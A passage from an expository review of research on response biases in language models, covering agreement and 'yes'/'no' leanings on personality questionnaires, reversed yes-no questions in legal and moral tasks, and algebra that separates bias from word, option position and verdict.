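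The result therefore doesn't depend on isolated questions or on one order of the options. It remains unclear whether the models tend towards agreement, high numbers or the end of the list. Meyer and colleagues ran these variations only on the open-weight models. They tested the proprietary models only in the standard set-up, with and without step-by-step reasoning on the personality test and without it on the risk tests.

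Larger open-weight models were slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the number of parameters was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about −0.29 to be significant, so a weak decline in bias with size could well be real. Splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters changed the consistency result by no more than 0.09 in any condition, so the bias isn't confined to very small models.

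The proprietary models did better, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice the median on openness and extraversion, and was between one and two times the median on neuroticism.

Meyer and colleagues add that proprietary models look consistently worse than people when compared with the average person instead of the median person, because averaging removes noise from the human data. But averaging also removes people's real biases, since those who lean toward "agree" cancel out those who lean toward "disagree". Comparing models with the median person seems fairer, and on that comparison the best models are close to people on some traits and clearly worse on others. The study covered only ten proprietary models, all available in spring 2026, so any general statement about such models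 is provisional.

Another possible source of bias is that the models had to answer. Meyer and colleagues told them to output one of the valid options and, for open-weight models, restricted the output to those options. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) recorded non-answers in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine recent models seven psychological tests in English and Chinese, and 13% of the items produced no usable answer even after repeated attempts. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 38%. The rate was about 25% for the extraversion items of the Big Five test, but below 3.4% for questions about dominance or sadistic impulses.

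A model that would otherwise decline an item about parties may give a default number when it has to answer, and that default would appear as bias in the equation. This may help explain why extraversion also has the highest forward-reverse correlation in the table above. Neither group tested this idea, and conscientiousness doesn't fit it well, since it has 22% non-answers but one of the lower correlations.

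### Why another group found the tests reliable

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, used the same 300-item questionnaire and reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested 18 models and reported that personality scores can be reliable and valid for some of them, especially larger instruction-tuned ones. The published version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), repeats this claim, but only "under specific prompting configurations".

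Serapio-García and colleagues took 50 short self-descriptions, containing sentences like "I like to remodel homes", and combined each with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options. This gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. For each item, they recorded the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability. They ran the usual checks separately for each model, treating its simulated respondents as the sample.

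Besides internal consistency, they checked whether the scores agreed with those from a second, 44-item Big Five questionnaire. The average correlation between matching traits was 0.90 for both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a large instruction-tuned model from Google. It was 0.28 for Mistral 7B Instruct, and between −0.01 and 0.05 for all the base models. They also compared the scores with 11 other questionnaires. More agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, for example, and the better models' scores showed the same pattern.

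One-sided keying cannot explain the high reliability, because the questionnaire is close to balanced, with 40–60% reversed items on each trait. For Flan-PaLM 62B, the reliability measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Agreement bias alone could not produce values that high. If personas differed only in bias and there were no noise, a 60-item scale with 24 reversed items would have an alpha of only about 0.59, and a more balanced scale would have a lower one. The personas' answers must therefore differ in ways that follow the content of the items.

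The two studies can both be right because they look at different kinds of variation. Serapio-García and colleagues compared personas within one model. The prompts create the differences between personas, while the model's tendency to answer "agree" or "disagree" may hardly change from one persona to the next. A constant tendency keeps the personas in the same order, so the test remains reliable even if every forward-only score is too high. Meyer and colleagues used no personas, so the trait varied little and the differences in this tendency between models became visible.

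The persona study shows that a capable model can answer a personality test in character. In a further experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues described the desired personality with adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent", at nine levels of intensity. In eleven of twelve models, scores closely followed the requested level, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. These results are useful for simulating respondents or giving a chatbot a certain manner, but they are weak evidence about a model's personality when nobody has described one. Meyer and colleagues set out to measure personality without such a description because it bears most directly on ordinary use.

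The choice of models explains some of the disagreement, though probably less than the personas do. The persona study included base models that failed, whereas all 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned. Small instruction-tuned models also did worse in the persona study, and Meyer and colleagues tested many small models. But model size made a big difference in the persona study and only a slight one in Meyer and colleagues' study.

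The persona approach still has problems. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84, but the reported gap between this and the correlations between different traits was only 0.28. Scores for different traits must therefore have correlated at about 0.56 on average, ignoring sign. Much of what looks like five traits in that model may be one general tendency, perhaps to come across well or badly. Sühr and colleagues also used personas but found almost no separation between forward and reversed items in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which is harder to reconcile with the favourable results. The two groups used different questionnaires and prompts, and it isn't clear which explains the disagreement.

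A more direct test would give many models the same personas and a balanced questionnaire, then estimate how much of the variance in answers comes from the persona, the model's default trait, and the model's tendency to agree or disagree regardless of an item's content.

### Later studies of what models differ in

The closest study to a replication of Meyer and colleagues supports part of their result. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) wrote a questionnaire for language models and gave it to 206 open-weight models, 183 of which produced enough answers to score. One scale covers claims of distress, loss of control and other experiences that developers tend to train assistants to deny. The other covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Each scale has 24 items, but only four are reversed, so by the equation two-thirds of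 any agreement bias stays in the score.

Plisiecki and colleagues estimated the tendency to say yes from two pairs of opposite statements, and the scores correlated with it at about 0.6. The distress and warmth scales correlated with each other at 0.36, but at only 0.03 once the researchers statistically removed that tendency. Most of the apparent link between distress and warmth therefore came from a tendency to agree or disagree with the statements on both scales.

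But the models also differ in ways that agreement bias can't explain. In an earlier round, Plisiecki and colleagues gave 41 models three versions of the questionnaire, each with entirely different sentences. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 across versions, while scores on different scales correlated at 0.27. If the models had differed only in how readily they agree, the second correlation should have been about as high as the first, because the scales consist mainly of forward items.

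A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 36% of the variance, well below the 81–90% that Meyer and colleagues found on human tests. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and an index based on four items will miss some of the bias. Still, one would expect a difference in this direction if models differ more in how they talk about having experiences than in extraversion or conscientiousness.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, also found evidence that item content matters. They gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Items about inner life tended to fall toward one end of the dimension and socially desirable items toward the other. Statements about emotional overwhelm and about friendship at work both correlated positively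 with it, which looks a little like indiscriminate agreement. But statements about impulsivity and loneliness correlated negatively, and a uniform lean toward "agree" would have made those correlations positive too. Ratings of the items' content explained only 22.1% of the variation between items, so most of what makes up this dimension is still unknown.

The nine models tested by Shao and colleagues also show a fairly clear common profile. On average they scored above the midpoint on agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and emotional stability, and below it on dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulses. A model that agreed with everything would also endorse harmful statements, which these models mostly rejected. This profile is hard to reconcile with the clustering near the midpoint, although nine commercial models are a very different sample from 56 mostly open-weight ones.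 It is compatible with the bias share, which concerns only differences between models.

Shao and colleagues also found that a model's answers were so similar across repeated runs that they could identify the model from its answers. We can't tell from this whether the stable differences are traits, because Meyer and colleagues found that response biases were also stable within a model, at least among tests of the same type. A model could therefore be recognisable by its response biases alone.

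It is harder to show that questionnaire scores predict anything outside questionnaires. Serapio-García and colleagues checked validity largely with further questionnaires answered by the same personas. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, instead compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour. He wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and reversed about half of the rating-scale statements. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times. Alpha was at least 0.93 on all five resulting scales. Then 151 people rated the models' replies to ordinary requests.

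Models' self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings. The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait on which the human ratings were most reliable. It was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but self-reported wordiness correlated only weakly (0.12) with the number of words the models wrote.

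## Experiments that ask the same question as agree and disagree

Two personality items are seldom exact opposites, and nobody knows how extraverted a language model is. Yes-no questions about a definite claim can avoid both problems. "Is this clause valid?" and "Is this clause void?" require opposite answers from anyone with a view of the clause, so a model that says "yes" to both has contradicted itself. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), which applies the idea to moral dilemmas, points out that the coherent pattern of answers to such a pair is known in advance. Any departure from that pattern must come from how the model handles the wording.

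Researchers reverse a question in two ways. They can reverse the claim, by asking whether a clause is "void" instead of "valid", or keep the claim and reverse the verb, by asking "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The two methods detect different biases.

### Older models and opinion questions

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 176 two-option questions from a large US opinion panel and rewrote each one to suggest the first option. For example, the new version of a question about whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak began with "Wouldn't you agree" and suggested "united". The suggested answer was option A in both versions, so a preference for the first position or for the letter A should affect both equally. They collected 50 answers to each version from nine models of the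 Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation.

The suggested answer became significantly more common in six models and less common in one, with no clear change in the other two. The largest increase was 18.5 percentage points, for Solar, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 70B. The one decrease was 11.9 points, for the base model Llama 2 13B. Most of these models therefore moved in the same direction as people on acquiescence, although the paper concludes from five biases together that language models generally don't reproduce human response biases.

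Some of this movement may be sensitivity to any change in the text. Scrambling the letters inside words moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 28.7 points, while the suggestive wording moved them by only 5.5. However, typos and scrambled letters had no significant effect on the three models with the largest increases. A more serious problem is that the rewritten questions suggested only the first option. A model that agrees when asked "Wouldn't you agree that the country is more united?" might not agree when the question says "more divided" instead. Only agreement with both versions would show that the model agrees regardless of content.

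Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used GPT-4 to write questions on topics such as euthanasia and animal rights, and recorded whether "yes" to each question meant support or opposition. For example, "yes" supports animal rights if the question is whether animals should have the same rights as humans, but opposes them if the question is whether one supports factory farming. The models, which included Llama 3 and GPT-4o, leaned toward "yes" on both kinds of question, and more strongly when "yes" meant support. The options were in random order, so their position can't explain the lean.

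This lean had little effect on the models' consistency, which hardly changed when Moore and colleagues looked only at questions where "yes" meant support. Part of the lean may not be a bias, because the questions on a topic are not strict opposites. Someone can reasonably think that euthanasia is morally acceptable and also that people could misuse it if it were legal, but the coding counts these two "yes" answers as opposite positions.

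*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) used closer opposites. The study took 239 policy statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries and reversed each in two ways, once by adding "not" and once by changing a verb or adjective. It also included paraphrases, which should leave the answer unchanged. It measured the match between answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of answers are identical, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often. A good respondent should have a kappa near 1 for paraphrases and near −1 for reversals.

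| Respondent | Paraphrased | Negated | Opposite wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Llama 2 70B handled paraphrases as well as the students did but was much worse at reversals, so general randomness doesn't explain its trouble with them. Trouble with the word "not" isn't the whole explanation either, because the reversals without "not" were about as hard. But kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, since a model gets the same poor score whether it agrees with both a statement and its reversal or rejects both.

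Ceron and colleagues also tested how agreement bias would affect a political score by simulating a respondent that agrees with every statement. It came out closer to left-wing and centrist parties than to right-wing ones, because right-wing parties had rejected more of the statements. A tendency to agree could therefore make a model look left-wing, but it can't be the whole reason these models do. On statements where a model's answers stayed consistent under every rewording, they matched left-wing parties most closely both when the model agreed and when it disagreed.

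### Braun's test of five wordings

The study by Braun, introduced earlier, is much larger and uses questions with known correct answers. It covers 7,595 items from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. All the texts are legal, but some of the tasks need little legal knowledge, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term. Each item came in five wordings. For the definition task they were:

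- What type of sentence is this? ("Definition" or "Other")
- Is the sentence defining a term?
- Do you agree that the sentence is defining a term?
- Don't you agree that the sentence is defining a term?
- Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?

The last four wordings take "yes" or "no". Braun used the first, neutral wording as the baseline. In English, switching to the plain yes-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 203% (Mistral Small 24B). In four of the five models, "no" was also more common than the second option had been when the question used "disagree". These increases are the basis for the earlier conclusion that the models favour the word "no". No clear pattern appeared in German or Polish.

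The published counts don't support this conclusion well. One problem is the comparison for the "disagree" question. Answering "no" to it means choosing the first option, but the reported percentages compare the number of noes with the number of times the model chose the second option under the neutral wording. Under that wording, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times and the second 479 times. With perfect consistency, it would have said "no" to the "disagree" question 2,915 times, a 509% increase by this measure. It said "no" 1,390 times, which is reported as a 190% increase but is less than half the number that consistency required.

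The neutral baseline is also a problem because the models favored the first option. That option was correct for 1,679 of the 3,394 English items (49%), but the models chose it for between 52% and 88% of them. On one task, which asks whether a clause stops a party from soliciting the other's customers, all five models answered "Restricted" for all 84 clauses, although only half were restrictive. When the task was reworded as a plain yes-no question, the same models got 94–98% right, and nearly all the additional "no" answers corrected mistakes from the baseline.

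The fixed option order could explain the inflated baseline. The wording of the options may matter too. On another task the options were "Cap" and "Uncapped", and a model might avoid "Uncapped" for a clause that doesn't mention a limit on liability. Without a version in the opposite order, we can't separate the effect of order from the effect of wording.

The correct answers are a better baseline. The correct answer to the English "agree" question is "no" 1,715 times. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" too rarely (837 and 1,115 times), while GPT-4o, Mistral and Llama 3.3 70B answered "no" too often (between 1,977 and 2,105 times each). Against this baseline, the models no longer show the common lean, described in the opening section, toward rejecting the first option.

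### Saying "yes" to both questions

Researchers can also compare the "agree" and "disagree" questions directly, without the neutral one. If a model classifies 60% of the claims as true, it should answer "yes" to "Do you agree?" 60% of the time and to "Do you disagree?" 40% of the time. The two rates should add up to 100% whatever share of the claims it classifies as true. The model answers "yes" too often if the sum is higher and "no" too often if it is lower.

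The following table applies this test to the English counts in Braun and splits each rate by whether the claim was true, using the results for individual tasks. These values are calculated from the published figures, and the paper does not report them.

| Model | "Yes" to "agree", true claims | "Yes" to "agree", false claims | "Yes" to "disagree", true claims | "Yes" to "disagree", false claims | Sum of overall "yes" rates |
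|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect respondent | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 43% | 58% | 60% | 1.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 72% | 12% | 78% | 79% | 1.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98% | 53% | 40% | 65% | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 7% | 95% | 89% | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 10% | 35% | 78% | 0.98 |

Four of the five models answer "yes" too often, which is the opposite of the published conclusion. If the excess is the same for both questions, it is 10–15 percentage points on each. GPT-4o is almost exactly balanced.

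The calculation assumes that the figures for "disagree" count literal yeses. The paper's text is unclear about this because it describes inverting the answers to that question. Literal yeses are far more plausible, because inverted figures would mean that GPT-4o was wrong about 95% of the customer-solicitation clauses under the "disagree" wording, even though it got 92% of them right under "agree".

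The split by true and false claims shows that a general pull toward "yes" does not explain the results well either. Llama 3.3 70B has the highest sum, yet it said "yes" to only 7% of false claims when asked whether it agreed. Nearly all its surplus comes from the "disagree" question, to which it said "yes" almost regardless of the claim. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral also said "yes" to that question about equally often for true and false claims. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these three models' answers to the "disagree" question about what they would otherwise say about the claim.

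Overlooking the "dis" in "disagree" explains some of this. On the definition task, Gemma said "yes" to "Do you disagree?" for 76% of the real definitions and 36% of the other sentences, roughly as if the question had been "Do you agree?". On the liability task, it mostly answered the question as written, saying "yes" for 16% of the clauses that contained a cap and 93% of those that didn't. A model that overlooks the "dis" mainly when the claim is true will say "yes" to nearly everything, because it agrees with the true claims and disagrees with the false ones.

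The same answers can therefore look like a lean toward "no" or a lean toward "yes". Models choose the first option too often on the neutral question, which makes later noes look excessive. Several models also can't handle the "disagree" question, and this adds extra yeses to the sum.

A comparison that avoids both questions gives some evidence of agreement bias. "Yes" means the same thing in the plain question, the "Do you agree" question and the "Don't you agree" question. In English, all five models said "yes" more often to "Do you agree" than to the plain question, and most often to "Don't you agree", with a total increase of 5 to 16 percentage points. Agreement bias would produce this pattern, but "Don't you agree" also hints at the asker's opinion, so part of the increase could be sycophancy. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi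 and colleagues sensibly treat replacing a word with its opposite and adding an expression that seeks agreement as separate changes.

The Polish counts resemble the English ones more than the published conclusion suggests. In Polish, the yes rates for "agree" and "disagree" add up to between 1.07 and 1.62, so they exceed 1 for all five models, and all five answered "yes" more often to "Don't you agree" than to the plain question. In German, the sums range from 0.85 to 1.34 and the wording has no consistent effect. Polish and German each have only one task, so the difference between them may come from the task.

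Other work also suggests a lean toward "no". Zhang and colleagues (2025) titled their study of framing effects *Yes is Harder than No*. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) found that models made more negative judgments when choosing between two answers than when answering on a continuous scale, both when giving opinions on value statements and when classifying the sentiment of a text. In the sentiment task, a negative judgment describes the text and doesn't express disagreement with anyone, so the result may have little to do with disagreement bias. A later section covers several possible explanations.

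### Newer models lean in both directions

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models, including several from 2026, on 14,320 short reasoning questions. A typical question states that someone must be at a party, then asks either "Is it true that" or "Is it false that" the person is probably there. Valid and invalid inferences each appear with both wordings, so "yes" is the correct answer in two of the four conditions. The researchers defined a model's bias as its accuracy when "yes" is correct minus its accuracy when "no" is correct, which ranges from +1 for a model that always says "yes" to −1 for one that always says "no".

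Fifteen models leaned toward "yes" and fourteen toward "no". The scores ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B to −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model. Meyer and colleagues also found models leaning both ways in their personality results. Hasan and colleagues compared four model families. The bias tended to shrink as models got larger in three of them, though not steadily in any of the three, and it grew in the fourth.

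For the weak models this is clearly a bias. Qwen3 0.6B said "yes" to nearly every question without a negation, whether or not the inference was valid. The stronger models' results are harder to interpret. Only nine models did better than chance both when "yes" was correct and when "no" was correct, and seven of those nine leaned toward "no". Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model, has a bias of −0.20, which comes entirely from the negated questions. On those, it was right 76% of the time when the answer was "no" and 37% when the answer was "yes". On questions without a negation, it was right about 98% of the time for both valid and invalid inferences.

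Some of those supposed errors look defensible. Suppose a model is told that Anna might be at the party and is asked whether it is false that she is probably there. The benchmark counts "yes" as correct, because "probably" doesn't follow from "might". But a conclusion that doesn't follow can still be true, so a careful reader could answer "no" both to "Is it true?" and to "Is it false?". Questions about whether an inference is "valid" or "invalid" don't have this problem, because every inference is one or the other. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on those, after rounding, so its apparent lean toward "no" seems to come mostly from pairs of questions that aren't true opposites.

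Small changes to a negation can even reverse the direction of the lean. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with versions that use "not correct" and "not valid", which mean the same thing if read literally. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "yes" to 10% of the first group and 66% of the second, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 23.5% to 84.5%. Across all 29 models, accuracy fell from 52.3% to 33.6%. In conversation, people usually ask "Is it not correct that...?" to get the listener to confirm something, much as they ask "Don't you agree?" Answering "yes" to confirm the statement is normal English, even though the benchmark scores it as a mistake.

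These results describe immediate answers. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where a model allowed it, otherwise set it to the lowest level, and read only the first word of the answer. Models that reason before answering may handle negated questions better.

### What reversing the claim or the verb can identify

A little algebra shows why it matters whether a study reverses the claim or the verb. Let s be the share of clauses that a model would judge valid if it had no bias. Let a be a pull toward accepting whatever claim the question contains, and y a pull toward answering "yes". Assuming that every clause is either valid or void and that the pulls simply add up, the expected shares of "yes" are:

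| Question | Expected share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Do you agree that this clause is valid? | s + a + y |
| Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | 1 − s − a + y |
| Do you agree that this clause is void? | 1 − s + a + y |

The first two add up to 1 + 2y. The pull toward accepting claims cancels out, because a model that accepts every claim will say "yes" when asked if it agrees and "no" when asked if it disagrees, and these answers are consistent. The sums calculated from the data in Braun therefore can't detect agreement bias in the strict sense, even if every model understands the word "disagree".

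The first and third questions add up to 1 + 2a + 2y, so reversing the claim detects a tendency to accept claims (a) but mixes it with a tendency to say "yes" (y). Asking all three questions makes it possible to separate the two tendencies, because half the difference between the two sums is a. Braun reversed only the verb, and Ceron and colleagues reversed only the claim, so neither study has the data for this calculation.

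Even with all three questions, y still combines several possible effects. A model may prefer the word "yes", prefer the option that the instructions name first, or tend to affirm whatever the question as a whole proposes, including "you disagree". In the usual "Yes or No" format, these tendencies all favor the same answer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates them by changing the answer words and their order as well as the question.

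## Experiments that separate the word "yes", its position and the verdict

Language models can give contradictory moral advice when someone asks the same question the other way round. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) measured this in four models and compared them with people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The typical model answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

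Some of these noes could come from omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, because "yes" usually means taking action. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies. The first gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. The second study, with 474 new participants, therefore reworded the dilemmas so that either "yes" or "no" could mean taking the same action. The models still leaned toward "no", but people did not.

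A third study used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two versions of a question, and the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported GPT-4o as an exception, so the bias may not affect every model.

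In a fourth study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, but the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. At least for this model, the lean toward "no" seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

These studies show that the answers shift, but they can't show whether the models favour the word "no", the last option or a verdict of rejection. All three coincide when a question ends with "answer yes or no", so collecting more answers to the same question doesn't separate them. The lean toward "no" that Braun reported is ambiguous in the same way.

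### Switching the verb, the order and the labels

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separated these preferences by varying the question, the order of the options and the answer labels independently. The study uses 20 dilemmas, 19 of them copied word for word from Cheung and colleagues, on subjects such as assisted suicide and the killing of a tyrant. Each sets an action with better overall consequences against a moral rule. A later version, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much the model reasons before it answers. It comprises 1.35 million requests, each in a fresh conversation.

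The basic pair of questions is "Do you approve" of the action and "Do you oppose" it, with nothing else changed. Let p₁ be the share of "yes" answers to "approve" and p₂ the share of "no" answers to "oppose". Both measure support for the action, so a model without bias should have p₁ = p₂. The pair gives two numbers:

stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

bias = p₁ − p₂

Swapping p₁ and p₂ leaves the stance unchanged and reverses the sign of the bias, so the stance is the symmetric part of the pair and the bias is the antisymmetric part. Both range from −1 to +1, and a negative bias is a lean toward "no". The formulas are the same as the trait and bias formulas for reversed items, with "yes" coded as +1 and "no" as −1.

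Suppose a model says "yes" to "approve" 30% of the time and "no" to "oppose" 90% of the time. Its stance is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, which is mild support, and its bias is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. A researcher would conclude that the model is against the action from the "approve" question alone, but strongly in favour from the "oppose" question alone.

The next step is to repeat both questions with "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". Changing the order reverses the bias caused by a preference for a position, but not the bias caused by a preference for a word. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias was −0.91 with "yes" first, and the published components imply about −0.48 with "no" first. The average, −0.70, is the bias from the word. Half the difference, −0.21, is the bias from position. Here it is a pull toward the last option, whereas people usually favor earlier options in printed lists.

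The part of the bias that follows the word could be a preference for the word itself or for the verdict it expresses, because "no" is both a word and a rejection. Huang therefore had the models answer with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. Combining two verbs, two meanings for each letter and two orders gives eight versions of the question. Averaging over all eight cancels any preference for a letter or a position. If the model still affirms more often than it rejects, it has verdict attachment. But the instruction still contains the words "yes" and "no", so verdict attachment could include a preference for whichever letter stands next to "yes".

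Finally, the models rated how morally acceptable each course of action was, without any yes-no question. The action's rating minus its alternative's, rescaled to run from −1 to +1, gives a second estimate of the stance, θ. The ratings came from 24 versions of the rating question, which varied in wording, scale length, scale direction and which course of action the model rated.

### The same lean can have different causes

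The table shows results from the later version. The first three columns of numbers come from yes-no questions, and the last comes from the questions with letters.

| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Part due to word | Part due to position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
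| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

When "yes" came first, the 95% interval for the bias was entirely below zero in twelve of the 23 configurations and entirely above zero in three. The large negative values all came from Claude models, so the lean that Cheung and colleagues found isn't a general property of newer models.

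Sonnet 4.5 answers "no" to nearly everything, but it has almost no verdict attachment. If it had a general tendency to reject, it would also choose whichever letter stood for "no". Instead, it strongly favors one letter regardless of its meaning (0.40), so an experiment that replaces the words with letters also needs to swap the letters' meanings.

Missing answers make the exact values for this model uncertain. The −0.91 comes from the 43% of question sets in which every answer was readable, and the letter results cover only 11 dilemmas. But even if the bias were zero in the other 57% of question sets, the average would still be about −0.4.

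GPT-5.6-Luna has the opposite pattern. The interval for its bias on the yes-no questions includes zero, so a researcher who tested only those would consider it unbiased. When it answered with letters, the published averages imply that it affirmed about 57% of the "approve" questions and 85% of the "oppose" questions. Answering with "1" and "2" or with plus and minus signs gave nearly the same verdict attachment (+0.38 and +0.39).

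It isn't clear why this tendency disappears when Luna answers in words. A preference for the word "no" of about −0.45 would cancel it if the two effects add up. But Luna leaned toward "I do" over "I do not" (+0.29) and had almost no preference between the Chinese words for yes and no (+0.02). Luna may treat the English "no" differently from other negative answers, or asking for a letter may change how it handles the question.

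The first version of the study concluded that verdict attachment was about zero in every frontier model. The later version added Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and Sonnet 5, which have the largest values. These results also bear on the choice of term. Huang at first avoided "acquiescence" because the lean seemed to follow words and positions, but a tendency to affirm both approving and opposing something is much closer to what psychologists mean by it.

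### When approving and opposing are not opposites

All of these values assume that a respondent who doesn't approve of an action opposes it. Someone who is torn might honestly answer "no" to both questions, and the formula would count this as a bias toward "no". Huang addresses this partly by comparing two models. Sonnet 4.5 was close to undecided on all 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and GPT-5.4 mini on 17, yet the part of the bias due to the word was −0.70 for Sonnet and about zero for mini. The two models could interpret "oppose" differently, so the results with letters are better evidence. A respondent who honestly meant "no" to both questions would still choose the letter that stood for "no", but Sonnet's lean toward "no" vanished when letters replaced the words.

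A further experiment, run on three configurations without reasoning, replaced the approve-oppose pair with two complete questions, one about each course of action, much as Cheung and colleagues had done. With "yes" first, the bias grew from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, and Luna now leaned toward the word "no" (−0.29, compared with −0.03 before). The +0.42 therefore applies only to the approve-oppose questions, and Luna may not in general affirm more than it rejects.

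The algebra at the end of the previous section suggests why all three models moved toward "no". Switching the verb cancels any pull toward accepting or rejecting the action a question names, but asking about the opposite action does not. By that algebra, the changes for Haiku and Luna correspond to a pull of roughly 10 to 15 percentage points toward rejecting whichever action is named, which would be disagreement bias in the strict sense. (Sonnet had little room to move.) This rough calculation is not Huang's. The new questions also changed more than the direction of the claim, and both actions in a dilemma may be bad enough to reject.

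When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered questions closer to Cheung and colleagues' original wording, "no" to both members of a pair was far more common than "yes" to both. The difference was 0.83 to 0.86 for Sonnet and 0.48 to 0.58 for Haiku, depending on the second question. These figures are averaged over the two answer orders, so position can't explain the difference. But in the first version of the study, another Claude Sonnet given the original wording had a bias of only −0.12, which averaging over the orders reduced to about zero. Huang didn't test the four older models from the original finding, so their lean toward "no" could have had any of these causes.

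### Why the bias is largest near a tie

A model that strongly favours an action will say so whichever way the question runs. When it is nearly undecided, a small push toward one answer can change the result. Huang describes this with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability:

p₁ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₂ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here θ is the stance from the ratings, and m is the push from the wording, in the same units. The number s describes how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. A small s means the model switches abruptly from rejecting to supporting an action once θ passes zero.

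If m = −0.3 and s = 0.3, a dilemma with θ = 0 has p₁ = 27% and p₂ = 73%, so the bias is −0.46. With θ = 0.9, the shares are 88% and 98%, so the bias is only −0.10, even though the push from the wording is the same.

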